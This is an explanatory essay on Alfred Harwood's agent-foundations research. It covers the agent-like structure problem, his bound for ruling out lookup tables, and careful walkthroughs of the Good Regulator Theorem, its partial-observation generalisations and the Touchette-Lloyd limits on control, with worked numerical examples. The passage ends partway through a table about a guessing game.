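# Alfred Harwood on the Good Regulator Theorem and selection theorems

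## Who is Alfred Harwood, and what question is he trying to answer?

Alfred Harwood is a researcher in agent foundations, a small field that uses mathematics to study agents, meaning living or artificial systems that steer the world towards particular outcomes. He and Alex Altair lead Dovetail Research, which works on this subject. Harwood is best known for a plain restatement of the Good Regulator Theorem, a 1970 result that people often cite as proof that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. In that piece and much of his other work since 2024, he asks whether a system that behaves like an agent has to be built like one inside.

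### From quantum feedback to Dovetail

According to Dovetail's *Contributors* page, Harwood studied Natural Sciences and then took a PhD in physics at University College London, on feedback loops in quantum mechanics. In a feedback loop, a controller receives information from a system and acts back on it. Harwood and Serafini (2019), in *Ultimate squeezing through coherent quantum feedback*, compared two ways of controlling a quantum system by feedback. The controller can measure the system and act on the reading, which turns quantum information into ordinary information, or the information can stay quantum throughout the loop, which is called coherent feedback. Coherent feedback had already proved better at a number of tasks, but Harwood and Serafini found situations where measurement does better in principle. Harwood's later work uses little of this physics, but it shares the interest in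 what a controller can know about the thing it controls.

Harwood came to agent foundations in January 2024 through AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects, where he was in a team of six led by Altair. Altair (2024) explains in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that three months was too short to find and prove a theorem, so the team worked on preliminary questions, such as what it could mean mathematically for one thing to be a model of another.

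That September Altair advertised a paid fellowship, funded with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI risk. One member of the camp team, Harwood, went straight into the fellowship, and three of the fourteen applicants joined him. Altair (2025) reports in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that the fellows produced no papers in the first three months because they did not yet have results to put in them. They mostly wrote explainers of existing theorems, along with two posts of small original results. Altair had encouraged the explainers on the grounds that writing one shows you exactly what you don't understand. Much of Harwood's work has consisted of such explainers.

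The fellowship grew into Dovetail. In 2025 the group won a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships in which Harwood and Altair would lead four to six other people. The research is purely mathematical. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also funded the research for *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment*, published in February 2026.

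### The agent-like structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, another agent-foundations researcher, asked in an August 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, lists the post on its *Agent-Structure Problem* page alongside later attempts at an answer, including one of Harwood's. The implication is too vague to prove or refute until someone defines agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture.

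John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposed a version definite enough to judge prize entries by. The behaviour is robustly steering distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. A system that behaves this way very probably has a structure that includes a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching one as the system grows or the pressure on it increases. The search process is a component that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan for reaching it. It must be largely sealed off from the rest of the system, with only goals going in and plans coming out. The world model is a second such component, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search. Wentworth left open what those queries would look like.

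Altair's account for the camp team has a third part, a representation of the agent's values, which picks out the preferred outcome among those the world model predicts. Harwood uses "agent-like structure" to mean a world model, a search process and some representation of values.

A capable agent may not need separate parts for modelling and planning. One commenter on Wentworth's post described an agent that starts with a rough plan and improves it in rounds. In each round it samples many possible models of the world, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts the plan in the direction each model favours, in proportion to the scores. This agent should end up with the same plan as one that first settles on its beliefs and then plans, but its overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in memory. The commenter conceded that combining the two generally takes more computation,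 and thought the interesting result would be a proof that efficiency requires separating modelling from planning.

That would be a selection theorem, a result about what structure a system must have, given that some process selected it for certain behaviour. The process might be natural selection, the training of an AI model or competition in a market. Wentworth (2021) introduced the term in *Selection Theorems* and used it more loosely. A theorem could qualify without mentioning selection, for instance by describing the systems that do best at some task, since a selection process would tend to favour those systems. It could also address only one aspect of an agent.

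Several of Wentworth's own examples are behavioural results, which describe how a system's outputs depend on its inputs but not how it produces them. Coherence theorems, for example, show that any strategy that no other strategy beats across the board is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. A system can act *as if* it did this without storing a single value or probability. So although Wentworth had listed the coherence theorems and the Good Regulator Theorem as selection theorems in 2021, a year later he ruled out both as solutions to the agent-like structure problem, writing that "Behavior equivalence gets no credit." He also excluded solutions in which nothing about the environment is hidden from the agent, since the real world is not like that.

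### Measuring information in bits

Many of Harwood's results use two quantities from information theory. The first is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because you can usually, but not always, guess the result.

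The second quantity is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. If the reports are always right, each one removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the toss, so the mutual information is one bit. If the friend answers at random, it is zero. If the friend is right nine times in ten, hearing "heads" leaves you with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the nine-in-ten coin, so the report removed about 0.53 bits. If we replace the toss with the state of the world and the report with an agent's action, mutual information measures how much an observer could learn about the world by watching the agent.

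### Ruling out lookup tables

The standard example of behaviour without structure is a lookup table, which can list any agent's responses to a large set of inputs. A machine that finds the matching row and prints the response behaves exactly as the agent would on those inputs, but it has no world model, no search over plans and no values. Because a large enough table can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, no finite number of tests can distinguish an agent from a lookup table.

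*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) showed that you can distinguish a lookup table from a program that computes its answers if you also know the length of the program inside the box. A program that adds one to its input stays the same length however many inputs you test it on and however long they are. A table needs another row for every input it gets right, so a table with enough correct answers would be longer than the program in the box.

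Harwood needed the length of the shortest possible table to say how many answers are enough. His first example is a box that seems to add one, tested on a hundred strings of a billion bits each. A table that writes out every input and output in full takes at least 200 billion bits. Another table could store a short codeword for each string and use small programs to encode the inputs and decode the outputs. Harwood still counts this as a table because it stores an item for every input and every output.

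Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that it covers m/2 tested inputs. If string number i appears nᵢ times and its codeword is lᵢ bits long, the whole table takes up the sum of nᵢlᵢ. The codewords cannot all be short. For a program to read them off one after another without dividers, they must satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1

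This works like a budget. A one-bit codeword uses up half of it, a two-bit codeword a quarter, and so on. Harwood minimised the total length within the budget and found that the best length for each codeword is log₂(m/nᵢ), so that the commonest strings get the shortest codes. The shortest table then has length

L = n₁ log₂(m/n₁) + n₂ log₂(m/n₂) + … = m × H,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random from the table.

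If all the entries are different, H is log₂ m and the table needs m log₂ m bits. For the hundred inputs of a billion bits each, that comes to about 1,500 bits, a huge saving. But the total still grows slightly faster than the number of rows, because a longer table needs longer codewords to keep its entries distinct. The bound also leaves out the programs that encode, decode and search, and an encoder that can recognise a hundred arbitrary billion-bit strings may be large.

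Harwood's worked example is a box that contains a program one million bits long and appears to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. Setting m log₂ m equal to a million gives m ≈ 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table if all the inputs and outputs are different. A function that sends many inputs to the same output needs a smaller table, so the test is faster with inputs whose outputs vary. For a function with few possible inputs, the test may never rule out a table, because the table can be shorter than a program that does the calculation.

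A program that beats the bound must be exploiting some regularity in the function. It might be computing a different function from the one the tester has in mind, because the two could agree on every input tried so far. Harwood calls the result a "very weak" selection theorem, which seems right, since showing that a program is not a table falls far short of showing that it has a world model, a search process and values. Still, the limit on the program's size lets us draw a conclusion about its structure that facts about its behaviour alone could not support.

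### Is a table so different from a computation?

Some commenters doubted that there is a real line between the two. One described a spectrum. A program might try every possible answer until one passes a check, or do a simple calculation and then consult a table, and it is unclear whether either counts as a lookup.

Harwood's reply about mixed programs was to ask whether the first step discards information. Take the function f(x) = (x mod N) + 2, where x mod N is the remainder when x is divided by N. A program could compute the remainder and then look up the answer in a table with N rows. Many inputs share a remainder, so the first step does more than re-encode the input, and the table has no separate row for each input. The program may well fall below the bound. Harwood accepts this because the remainder step captures something true about the function, and to that extent the program is computing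 it.

Harwood handled the guess-and-check program less well. He asked how it could check an answer without having already calculated it, and the commenter pointed out that you can often check a solution to an equation without knowing how to find one. The commenter is right, but the example doesn't contradict the bound, because a program of this kind stores no rows and so isn't a table in Harwood's sense.

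A table that first hashes its input is a more awkward case. It scrambles the input into a short number and looks up the row with that number, so it need not store the inputs. The commenter who raised this case suggested counting distinct outputs instead, and Harwood agreed that this is the right count for anyone who wants to exclude tables from every part of a program. His own bound applies only to programs that consist entirely of a table.

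Another commenter accepted the method but asked why anyone should care, since for most practical purposes computing a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood agreed about tables that cover every possible input. But such a table must be at least about as large as the number of inputs, which is too large for the cases he finds interesting. People don't store a row for every possible sensation, and someone could type far more sentences into a language model than it could store. A table of realistic size therefore lacks rows for some inputs, and on those inputs it behaves differently from a program that computes the function.

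This is also why he thinks structure matters for safety. Two AI systems may perform equally well in training, one by computing a good strategy and the other by repeating a memorised one, and then act differently in an untested setting. Someone who knows that a system has agent-like structure can better predict what it will do there. Harwood's second reason is that if selecting for some behaviour tends to produce agent-like structure, developers may want to avoid selecting for it, even where the behaviour is harmless in the setting they can observe, because the same structure could be dangerous elsewhere. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* rests on a broader version of this idea. The group calls it a bet that the safety of an AI system depends largely on general features of its architecture, and that these features can be understood mathematically.

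The commenter finally argued that whether a program is a lookup table almost never matters as much as which algorithm it runs, and Harwood called this fair. This limits the result, because predicting what a system will do on a new input takes some idea of what the system is, and the bound rules out only a lookup table.

Harwood has also questioned how far the world itself determines what goes on inside a system. In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), he disputed Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts. He argued that when systems do converge, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. The main reply was that weak or narrow systems may differ, but highly capable, general-purpose ones will end up with the same concepts whatever their goals, because modelling the world any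 other way takes vastly more computation or data. Harwood said this cleared up a lot for him.

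## What does the Good Regulator Theorem actually prove?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anyone who wants to control a complicated system has to model it. They wrote that people had previously treated modelling as one option among several, and that their theorem made it necessary. In their view, someone designing traffic control for an airport could start by modelling the traffic without worrying that the effort would be wasted, and neurologists could take it as settled that the brain models its environment.

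The theorem proves much less than this. As Harwood (2024) restates it in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible and adds no needless randomness always takes the same action in the same situation. He wrote the piece because the 1970 paper, which has at least 1,700 citations, is very hard to read, and the best explainer he could find was 44 pages long.

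One reader asked whether this could be the theorem, since it had nothing to do with modelling and seemed too obviously true to be interesting. Harwood agreed, and said there was so much mysticism around the result that people often couldn't tell what it was. LessWrong's moderators featured the post, and worried in their notice that other researchers might cite the theorem because they believed the title and never checked the proof.

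### A system, a regulator and an outcome

The setup has three variables. The system S takes one of several states at random. The regulator R observes the state and takes an action. The state and the action together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S includes the bird's flight, R is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss.

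The regulator's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The theorem assumes that the regulator observes S perfectly and that only S and R affect Z. Wentworth and Harwood later relaxed both assumptions.

A "good" regulator must meet two conditions. The first is that no policy could make the entropy of Z lower. Conant and Ashby considered other standards, such as whether the outcome is in a desired set, or how far a measurement strays on average. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that you can only sort into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

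Entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is likely, so a hunter who always misses scores as well as one who never misses. Harwood borrows another example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote the 44-page explainer. A thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C) achieves low entropy, but at a useless temperature. Entropy also doesn't depend on how far apart the outcomes are. A room that spends half its time at 20°C and half at 21°C has the same entropy as one that spends half its time at 0°C and half at 40°C. Harwood therefore treats low entropy as necessary, or at least helpful, for a useful regulator, but not sufficient.

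The second condition rules out needless randomness. Suppose that in some state two actions lead to the same outcome. The regulator could always take the first, always take the second, or toss a coin. Conant and Ashby call the coin toss unnecessarily complex. This is a narrow idea of complexity, since it does not penalise a policy that uses five different actions where one would do. Harwood adopts the condition but leaves open whether it is convincing.

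### The proof

The proof depends on the fact that entropy falls when you make the probabilities of two outcomes more unequal and leave the others alone. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 1.49 bits. Moving 0.1 from the second outcome to the first changes the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to about 1.37 bits.

Harwood explains this by splitting the entropy into parts. Call the two outcomes a and b, and let λ be the probability that one or the other happens. You can imagine learning the outcome in two stages, first whether it is one of this pair and then exactly which outcome it is. The entropy is then

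H(Z) = g(λ) + λ H(pair) + (1 − λ) H(rest)

where g(λ) is the uncertainty about the first stage, H(pair) is the uncertainty between a and b if it is one of them, and H(rest) is the uncertainty among the other outcomes if it is not. Moving probability from b to a changes only H(pair). That term is largest when a and b are equally likely, and it falls as they become more unequal.

Suppose a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy, but in some state it sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to outcome b. Suppose also that a is at least as likely as b across all states of the system. If the regulator took the first action slightly more often in this state, and the second slightly less often, some probability would move from b to a. The entropy would then fall, which is impossible because it was already at its minimum. If b is more likely than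 a, the same argument works with the two swapped. This proves Conant and Ashby's main lemma, that an optimal regulator never randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes.

An optimal regulator can still choose randomly between actions that lead to the same outcome, but the second condition rules this out. Replacing the random choice with a fixed one doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so the entropy stays at its minimum. The regulator then has exactly one action for each state, so R is a deterministic function of S, which is all the theorem proves.

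To simplify the proof, Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same probabilities over outcomes. Harwood (2025) says in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that this assumption seems unnecessary. The argument above doesn't use the assumption, because it doesn't involve comparing one optimal regulator with another.

### An example with three states

Harwood's example has three equally likely states, three actions and three outcomes. The table shows a version of it, with dashes for combinations that don't matter to the calculation.

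| Action | State s₁ | State s₂ | State s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | z₁ | – | – |
| r₂ | z₃ | z₁ | – |
| r₃ | – | z₁ | z₁ |

Suppose the regulator takes r₂ in state s₂ and r₃ in state s₃, which both give z₁, but tosses a coin between r₁ and r₂ in state s₁. Half the time that it meets s₁, it ends up with z₃. The overall probability of z₁ is 5/6 and that of z₃ is 1/6, so

H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits

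Since z₁ is the more likely outcome, the regulator should always take r₁ in state s₁. The outcome is then always z₁, so the entropy is zero.

A regulator that made this change but tossed a coin between r₂ and r₃ in state s₂ would also have zero entropy. It would fail only the second condition, and always choosing the same one of those two actions in s₂ would make it good.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a deterministic regulator can be bad. A regulator that always took r₂ in state s₁ would get z₃ a third of the time. The entropy would be about 0.92 bits, which is worse than if the regulator chose between its actions in s₁ by tossing a coin.

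### Does the best policy depend on the probabilities?

The proof works for any probabilities over the system's states. Harwood writes that changing them will change the final entropy but "will not change the properties of a good regulator". This is true of the property in the theorem, which is that a good regulator is deterministic. But the best policy can change when the probabilities do, and a reader could easily take Harwood to mean that it can't.

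Suppose the regulator can steer s₁ to either z₁ or z₂, while s₂ always leads to z₁ and s₃ always leads to z₂. Let the probabilities of the three states be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the regulator steers s₁ to z₁, the outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is about 0.88 bits. If it steers s₁ to z₂, each outcome has probability 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, so z₁ is the better choice. Swapping the probabilities of s₂ and s₃ makes z₂ the better choice, although nothing about s₁ has changed. If s₂ and s₃ are equally likely, the two policies are equally good but give different probabilities over outcomes. Conant and Ashby assumed that such ties don't occur.

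Conant and Ashby recognized that the best mapping from states to actions will change as the probabilities do, and concluded that a model of a changing system must change too.

In his 2025 piece, Harwood gives the underlying reason, following a remark by Wentworth. A regulator that maximises expected utility can work out the best action for each situation separately. For one that minimises entropy, the best action in one situation depends on what happens in the others, because outcomes that are each predictable on their own can form an unpredictable mixture.

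### Is a good regulator a model?

Conant and Ashby had trouble deciding what a model is. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres Cathedral, then maps of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then subway maps that get only the connections right, and found no natural point at which things stop being models. They admitted that one could make almost any claim, including the one in their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". In the end they counted a regulator as a model of the system if its actions are a function of the system's states. On that definition, the theorem does show that good regulators are models.

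The definition is weak because it allows any function from states to actions. If the function gives a different action for every state, an observer can work out the state from the action. With three equally likely states, the action would give the observer about 1.58 bits, which is all the information there is about S. But the function can also give the same action for every state. In the table above, suppose that r₃ leads to z₁ in state s₁ as well. A regulator that always takes r₃ then has zero entropy and no randomness, so it is good in both senses, but watching it would tell an observer nothing about the system. Harwood doesn't think it sensible to call such a regulator a model. Nor is it "isomorphic" to the system, as the 1970 abstract said it would be, since that word normally implies a one-to-one match.

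Harwood says that, if he were being very generous, he might call determinism a necessary but not sufficient condition for a regulator to model its environment. Even this seems too generous, because a regulator with a detailed and accurate model could still choose at random between two actions that the model predicts are equally good. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex. So the word "every" in their title is also too strong.

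Harwood later pointed out that the theorem is also purely behavioural. It restricts which action follows which state, and a lookup table with one row for each state would satisfy it. The theorem covers only the finished policy, not how the rows were found. Finding the right ones may well take knowledge of the system, but a designer could have that knowledge, or the rows could come from trial and error.

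In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics, then proved versions that are more plausibly about models. Harwood is less critical of the original theorem. He thinks it is a neat result about random variables and entropy that doesn't show much about models.

### The thermostat dispute

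Harwood introduced the setup with a thermostat. S was the outside temperature, R the thermostat that measures it and turns on the heating or air conditioning, and Z the room temperature. Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the post, objected that an ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome, rather than the outside temperature, and compares it with the temperature the user has set. The regulator and the outcome therefore affect each other in a loop, and the theorem's diagram has no loops. Kennaway concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to any system that senses what it controls, which for him means every control system.

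Harwood replied that the diagram covers a single time step. To represent feedback, you can join several copies together, so that the temperature at one moment affects the thermostat at the next, and no variable affects itself. Kennaway did not accept this, arguing that time is continuous and that the causal relationships you find after dividing it into steps may depend on how long the steps are.

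Another commenter defended the steps, arguing that a room takes a minute or more to respond to its heater, so readings taken often enough lose nothing that matters. Kennaway answered that the delays were irrelevant and that good control doesn't need the kind of prediction the commenter had in mind. Precise temperature controllers commonly use a rule called PID, which sets the heating according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Kennaway found no sign of a model in the manual for one such controller. The commenter replied that PID control is not optimal in general, whereas the theorem is about optimal regulators.

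Cutting time into steps removes the loop, but the theorem still doesn't cover the thermostat. Let S be the room's temperature now, and Z its temperature at the next step. The thermostat can measure S, as the theorem requires. But Z also depends on the weather in the meantime, which the thermostat can't measure, so S and R alone don't determine Z. Kennaway is therefore right that the 1970 theorem leaves out ordinary thermostats, although the missing information is a bigger obstacle than the loop. Harwood's 2025 version allows for influences that the regulator can't observe.

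Conant and Ashby had already considered regulators that respond to errors, and thought them primitive. They gave the example of a cow, whose brain has a centre that generates more heat only after the blood has cooled. In practice, when cold air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and its blood warms up without cooling at all. A regulator that senses the cause of a disturbance can in principle cancel it completely, while one that responds only to the error always leaves some variation. Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that sense the cause, but maintained that the theorem covered both kinds. Their proof supports this only if the error-driven regulator can detect everything, apart from its own action, that affects the outcome. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it can't detect the weather.

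One commenter suggested that the theorem applies to a dishwasher, which runs its programme without checking the plates. Kennaway thought that control without feedback was almost a contradiction in terms, and that one might as well call the screws in a piece of furniture a controller. Someone else imagined a heating system that measures only the weather and works out what the room needs. Kennaway pointed out that it would need information about the walls, the power of the heater and any people or pets inside, all to save the cost of a thermometer. Such a system would need a model in the ordinary sense because it has no thermometer, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

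In the comments on the 2025 piece, Kennaway pressed Harwood for a practical example. Harwood called the setup a toy model and said he couldn't think of an example that would meet all the objections. He was sure the theorem was of little use for most practical control problems. He was interested in agents, because reducing entropy is often part of achieving a goal. A thermostat that lets a room's temperature vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C achieves an average of 25°C, but a better one keeps the room close to 25°C. Kennaway replied that a worse one could keep it just as close to 40°C, and that an agent using whatever means it has to reach a goal is practically the definition of a control system. Harwood suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name, but thought it was too late to change it after 55 years.

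### A version with feedback

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach to feedback. They study an agent and an environment that affect each other at every step, where the agent need not see the whole environment. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set K of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once inside it. This definition doesn't require minimising entropy.

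The observer can then treat an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in K. Suppose this belief is true. The agent acts, receives a sensor reading and moves to a new state, and the environment changes too. Because the pair of states can't leave K, the environment's new state must be one of those paired with the agent's new state. So the new belief includes every environment state that could follow from the old belief, the action and the reading. It may be less specific than the evidence would justify, which Virgo and colleagues treat as forgetting.

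For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. It turns the heating on when a reading is below 22°C and off otherwise, and the room never warms or cools by more than three degrees between readings. If the room starts in this range, it stays there. An observer can treat the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19°C and 22°C while the heating is on, and between 22°C and 25°C while it is off. These beliefs are always true, and they change when the readings cross 22°C.

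Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way. The result therefore applies to every good regulator, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the single belief an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would have beliefs that follow the case closely. Many animals and robots fall in between. Different observers can also attribute different beliefs to the same system, although real patterns in its behaviour limit their choices.

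Conant and Ashby concluded that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject that conclusion because a doorstop does its job without a model. Their theorem covers thermostats, at least when time moves in steps and nothing is random. They say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with randomness.

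## What must a regulator know when it sees only part of the system?

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't apply to a regulator that sees only part of the system, such as the first five bits of a ten-bit state. Wentworth and Harwood extended it to such cases, and an older result from control theory sets a limit on how much a regulator can achieve with the information it has.

### Choosing an action from a partial observation

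The new setup has a fourth variable, X, for what the regulator observes. X is related to the state S, but things the regulator can't see also affect S. The regulator chooses its action R based on X alone, and the outcome Z depends on S and R as before.

Each observation has a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each state given that observation. Harwood notes that the theorem doesn't require the regulator to have beliefs, although the term "posterior" usually implies that someone is updating a belief. Here the posterior describes only how often each state occurs with a given observation.

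In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth considered a regulator that maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Its expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation:

E[u] = P(x₁) × (expected utility after x₁) + P(x₂) × (expected utility after x₂) + …

The regulator's action after x₁ affects only the first term, so the regulator can choose the best action for each observation separately. If x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, each action has the same expected utility after either observation, so the same actions are best. When several actions tie, a regulator could take one after x₁ and another after x₂, but Wentworth rules this out as unnecessary complexity. The regulator's action then depends only on the posterior, so it behaves exactly like a regulator that calculates the posterior and then discards the observation.

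Sometimes the regulator can work out the state exactly from its observation. The posterior then gives that state a probability of one, and the action is a function of S, as in the original theorem. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby had this case in mind. It is more interesting than the case they proved, because the regulator may have to extract the state from a large amount of raw data instead of receiving it directly.

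Wentworth was not sure that his result would hold for a regulator that minimises entropy, because its best action after one observation can depend on what it does after other observations. He compared this to the problems of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

### Harwood's proof for entropy

Harwood answered this question in January 2025 in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. His proof changes what the regulator does after one observation and keeps the rest of its policy the same.

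Suppose that after some observation x, the regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ the rest of the time. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always took r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always took r₂. Both A and B include the outcomes after every other observation, which are the same in each. The actual distribution is a mixture:

P(Z) = qA + (1 − q)B

Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least as much entropy as the average of its ingredients:

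H(qA + (1 − q)B) ≥ qH(A) + (1 − q)H(B)

When q is strictly between zero and one, the two sides are equal only if A and B are the same distribution. If A and B differ, the mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of H(A) and H(B), and so more than the lower of the two. The regulator would do better by always choosing the action with the lower entropy, or either action if they tie. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between actions with the same distribution of outcomes. The ban on needless randomness rules out even this randomising, so R is a deterministic function of X.

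The proof avoids Wentworth's worry because it only has to show that a mixture of two different actions is worse than at least one of them, whatever the regulator does after other observations. It doesn't have to identify the best action. Harwood later told Kennaway that entropy doesn't lead to problems of embedded agency after all.

We still need to show that two observations with the same posterior get the same action. Harwood says only that a similar argument from concavity applies, but we can fill in the details. Suppose the regulator takes r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂. Since the posteriors match, knowing which of the two observations occurred gives no information about the state. The distribution of outcomes is therefore the same as if the regulator chose between r₁ and r₂ at random, independently of the state. If these actions lead to different distributions of outcomes, the previous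 argument shows that the regulator could lower the entropy by choosing one of them in both cases.

If the two actions lead to the same distribution, Harwood counts the difference between them as unnecessary complexity. He had defined that term as unnecessary randomness, but a regulator that always takes r₁ after x₁ and r₂ after x₂ is not random. The theorem therefore needs a slightly stronger condition than the original one.

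In the first version of the post, Harwood assumed that S and R completely determine the outcome, because any noise could count as part of S. He later realised that the proof doesn't need this assumption, since A and B are probability distributions whether their uncertainty comes from the unseen state or from chance events after the action.

### An example with three signals

Harwood's post has no numerical example, so this one is made up. A regulator sees one of three equally likely signals, a, b or c. The state S is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability 0.9 after a or b and with probability 0.1 after c. The regulator can leave the state alone (R = 0) or flip it (R = 1), so the outcome is Z = S XOR R.

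| After a | After b | After c | Probability that Z = 1 | Entropy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | leave | flip | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| leave | flip | flip | 0.63 | 0.95 bits |
| leave | toss a coin | flip | 0.77 | 0.78 bits |
| leave | leave | leave | 0.63 | 0.95 bits |

Signals a and b have the same posterior, and the best policy in the table treats them alike. Treating b like c doubles the entropy. Tossing a coin after b is an even mixture of the policies in the first two rows. Because entropy is concave, the mixture's entropy of 0.78 bits is above the two policies' average of 0.71.

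Flipping after a and b and leaving the state alone after c also gives 0.47 bits, because Z is then usually 0 instead of 1. So the best action after c depends on what the regulator does after a and b. If the aim were to make Z equal 1, flipping would be the best action after c whatever the regulator did after the other signals. The theorem still simplifies the search for the lowest entropy, because two posteriors and two actions leave only four policies to compare.

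A good regulator never needs more than the posterior. It may use less, and it can ignore the signal if one action is best in every state. Like the original theorem, Harwood's theorem and Wentworth's version for partial observation constrain only the regulator's behaviour, so a table with the entries "a: leave, b: leave, c: flip" would satisfy both even though it contains no probabilities.

Kennaway objected that the regulator cannot know Z. Harwood replied that a regulator that knows X and how its actions lead to outcomes can predict Z without seeing it.

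### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth also proved a stronger theorem, often called the Gooder Regulator Theorem. The regulator first sees X and stores information about it in a memory, M. It later sees a second observation, Y, which determines the "game", or how states and actions lead to outcomes. By then, all it has left of X is what it stored in M. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally and stores as little information as it can. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that, for any two values of X with different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game. M must therefore distinguish between those values, or the regulator would sometimes play badly. It must not distinguish between values with the same posterior, because that would store unnecessary information. The contents of M therefore match the posteriors one to one.

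In the example above, the regulator would have to remember whether the signal was c, but would not have to distinguish a from b. One bit is enough for this, and the memory need not contain the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. You could recover them only by also looking at how the regulator uses the bit. The theorem constrains the inside of the regulator only because it assumes that the regulator has a memory and that using less of it is better.

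### How much does each bit of information buy?

All these theorems describe optimal regulators. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a result that applies to any regulator, good or bad. Harwood and Altair explained it in two posts, the first published in December 2025.

For this theorem, S is the state of a system before the regulator acts and Z is its state afterwards. The reduction in entropy is ΔH = H(S) − H(Z). A blind policy is one whose action carries no information about S, for instance because it always takes the same action or tosses a coin. The theorem is

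ΔH ≤ ΔH(best blind policy) + I(S;R)

where I(S;R) is the mutual information between the state and the action. The blind term is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution.

The example with three signals meets this limit exactly. Flipping a bit, or leaving it alone, can't reduce its entropy unless you know something about it, so the blind term is zero. The best policy reduces the state's entropy from 0.95 bits to 0.47, and this reduction of 0.48 bits equals the mutual information between state and action. Touchette and Lloyd give a similar example in which the controller sees the bit itself and can remove all of its entropy.

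The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) starts by sorting the occasions on which the regulator acts according to the action it takes. On the occasions when it takes action r, the states have some distribution of their own, P(S|r). Looking only at these occasions, you couldn't tell the regulator from a blind policy that always takes r and happens to start from P(S|r). The reduction in entropy within this group therefore can't exceed the blind term. Averaging over all the actions gives

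H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ ΔH(best blind policy)

where H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about S once you know the action, and H(Z|R) is the same for Z. By definition, H(S) = H(S|R) + I(S;R). Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Z, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R). Putting these together gives the theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd also applied the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow quickly. If every available action lets the uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep it from growing.

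### A guessing game

Harwood and Altair illustrate the theorem with a game. A computer picks a string of five bits at random, and the player, who may see some of those bits first, enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees only the first few bits copies them and enters 1 for the rest.

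| Bits seen | Final entropy | Reduction | Least information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
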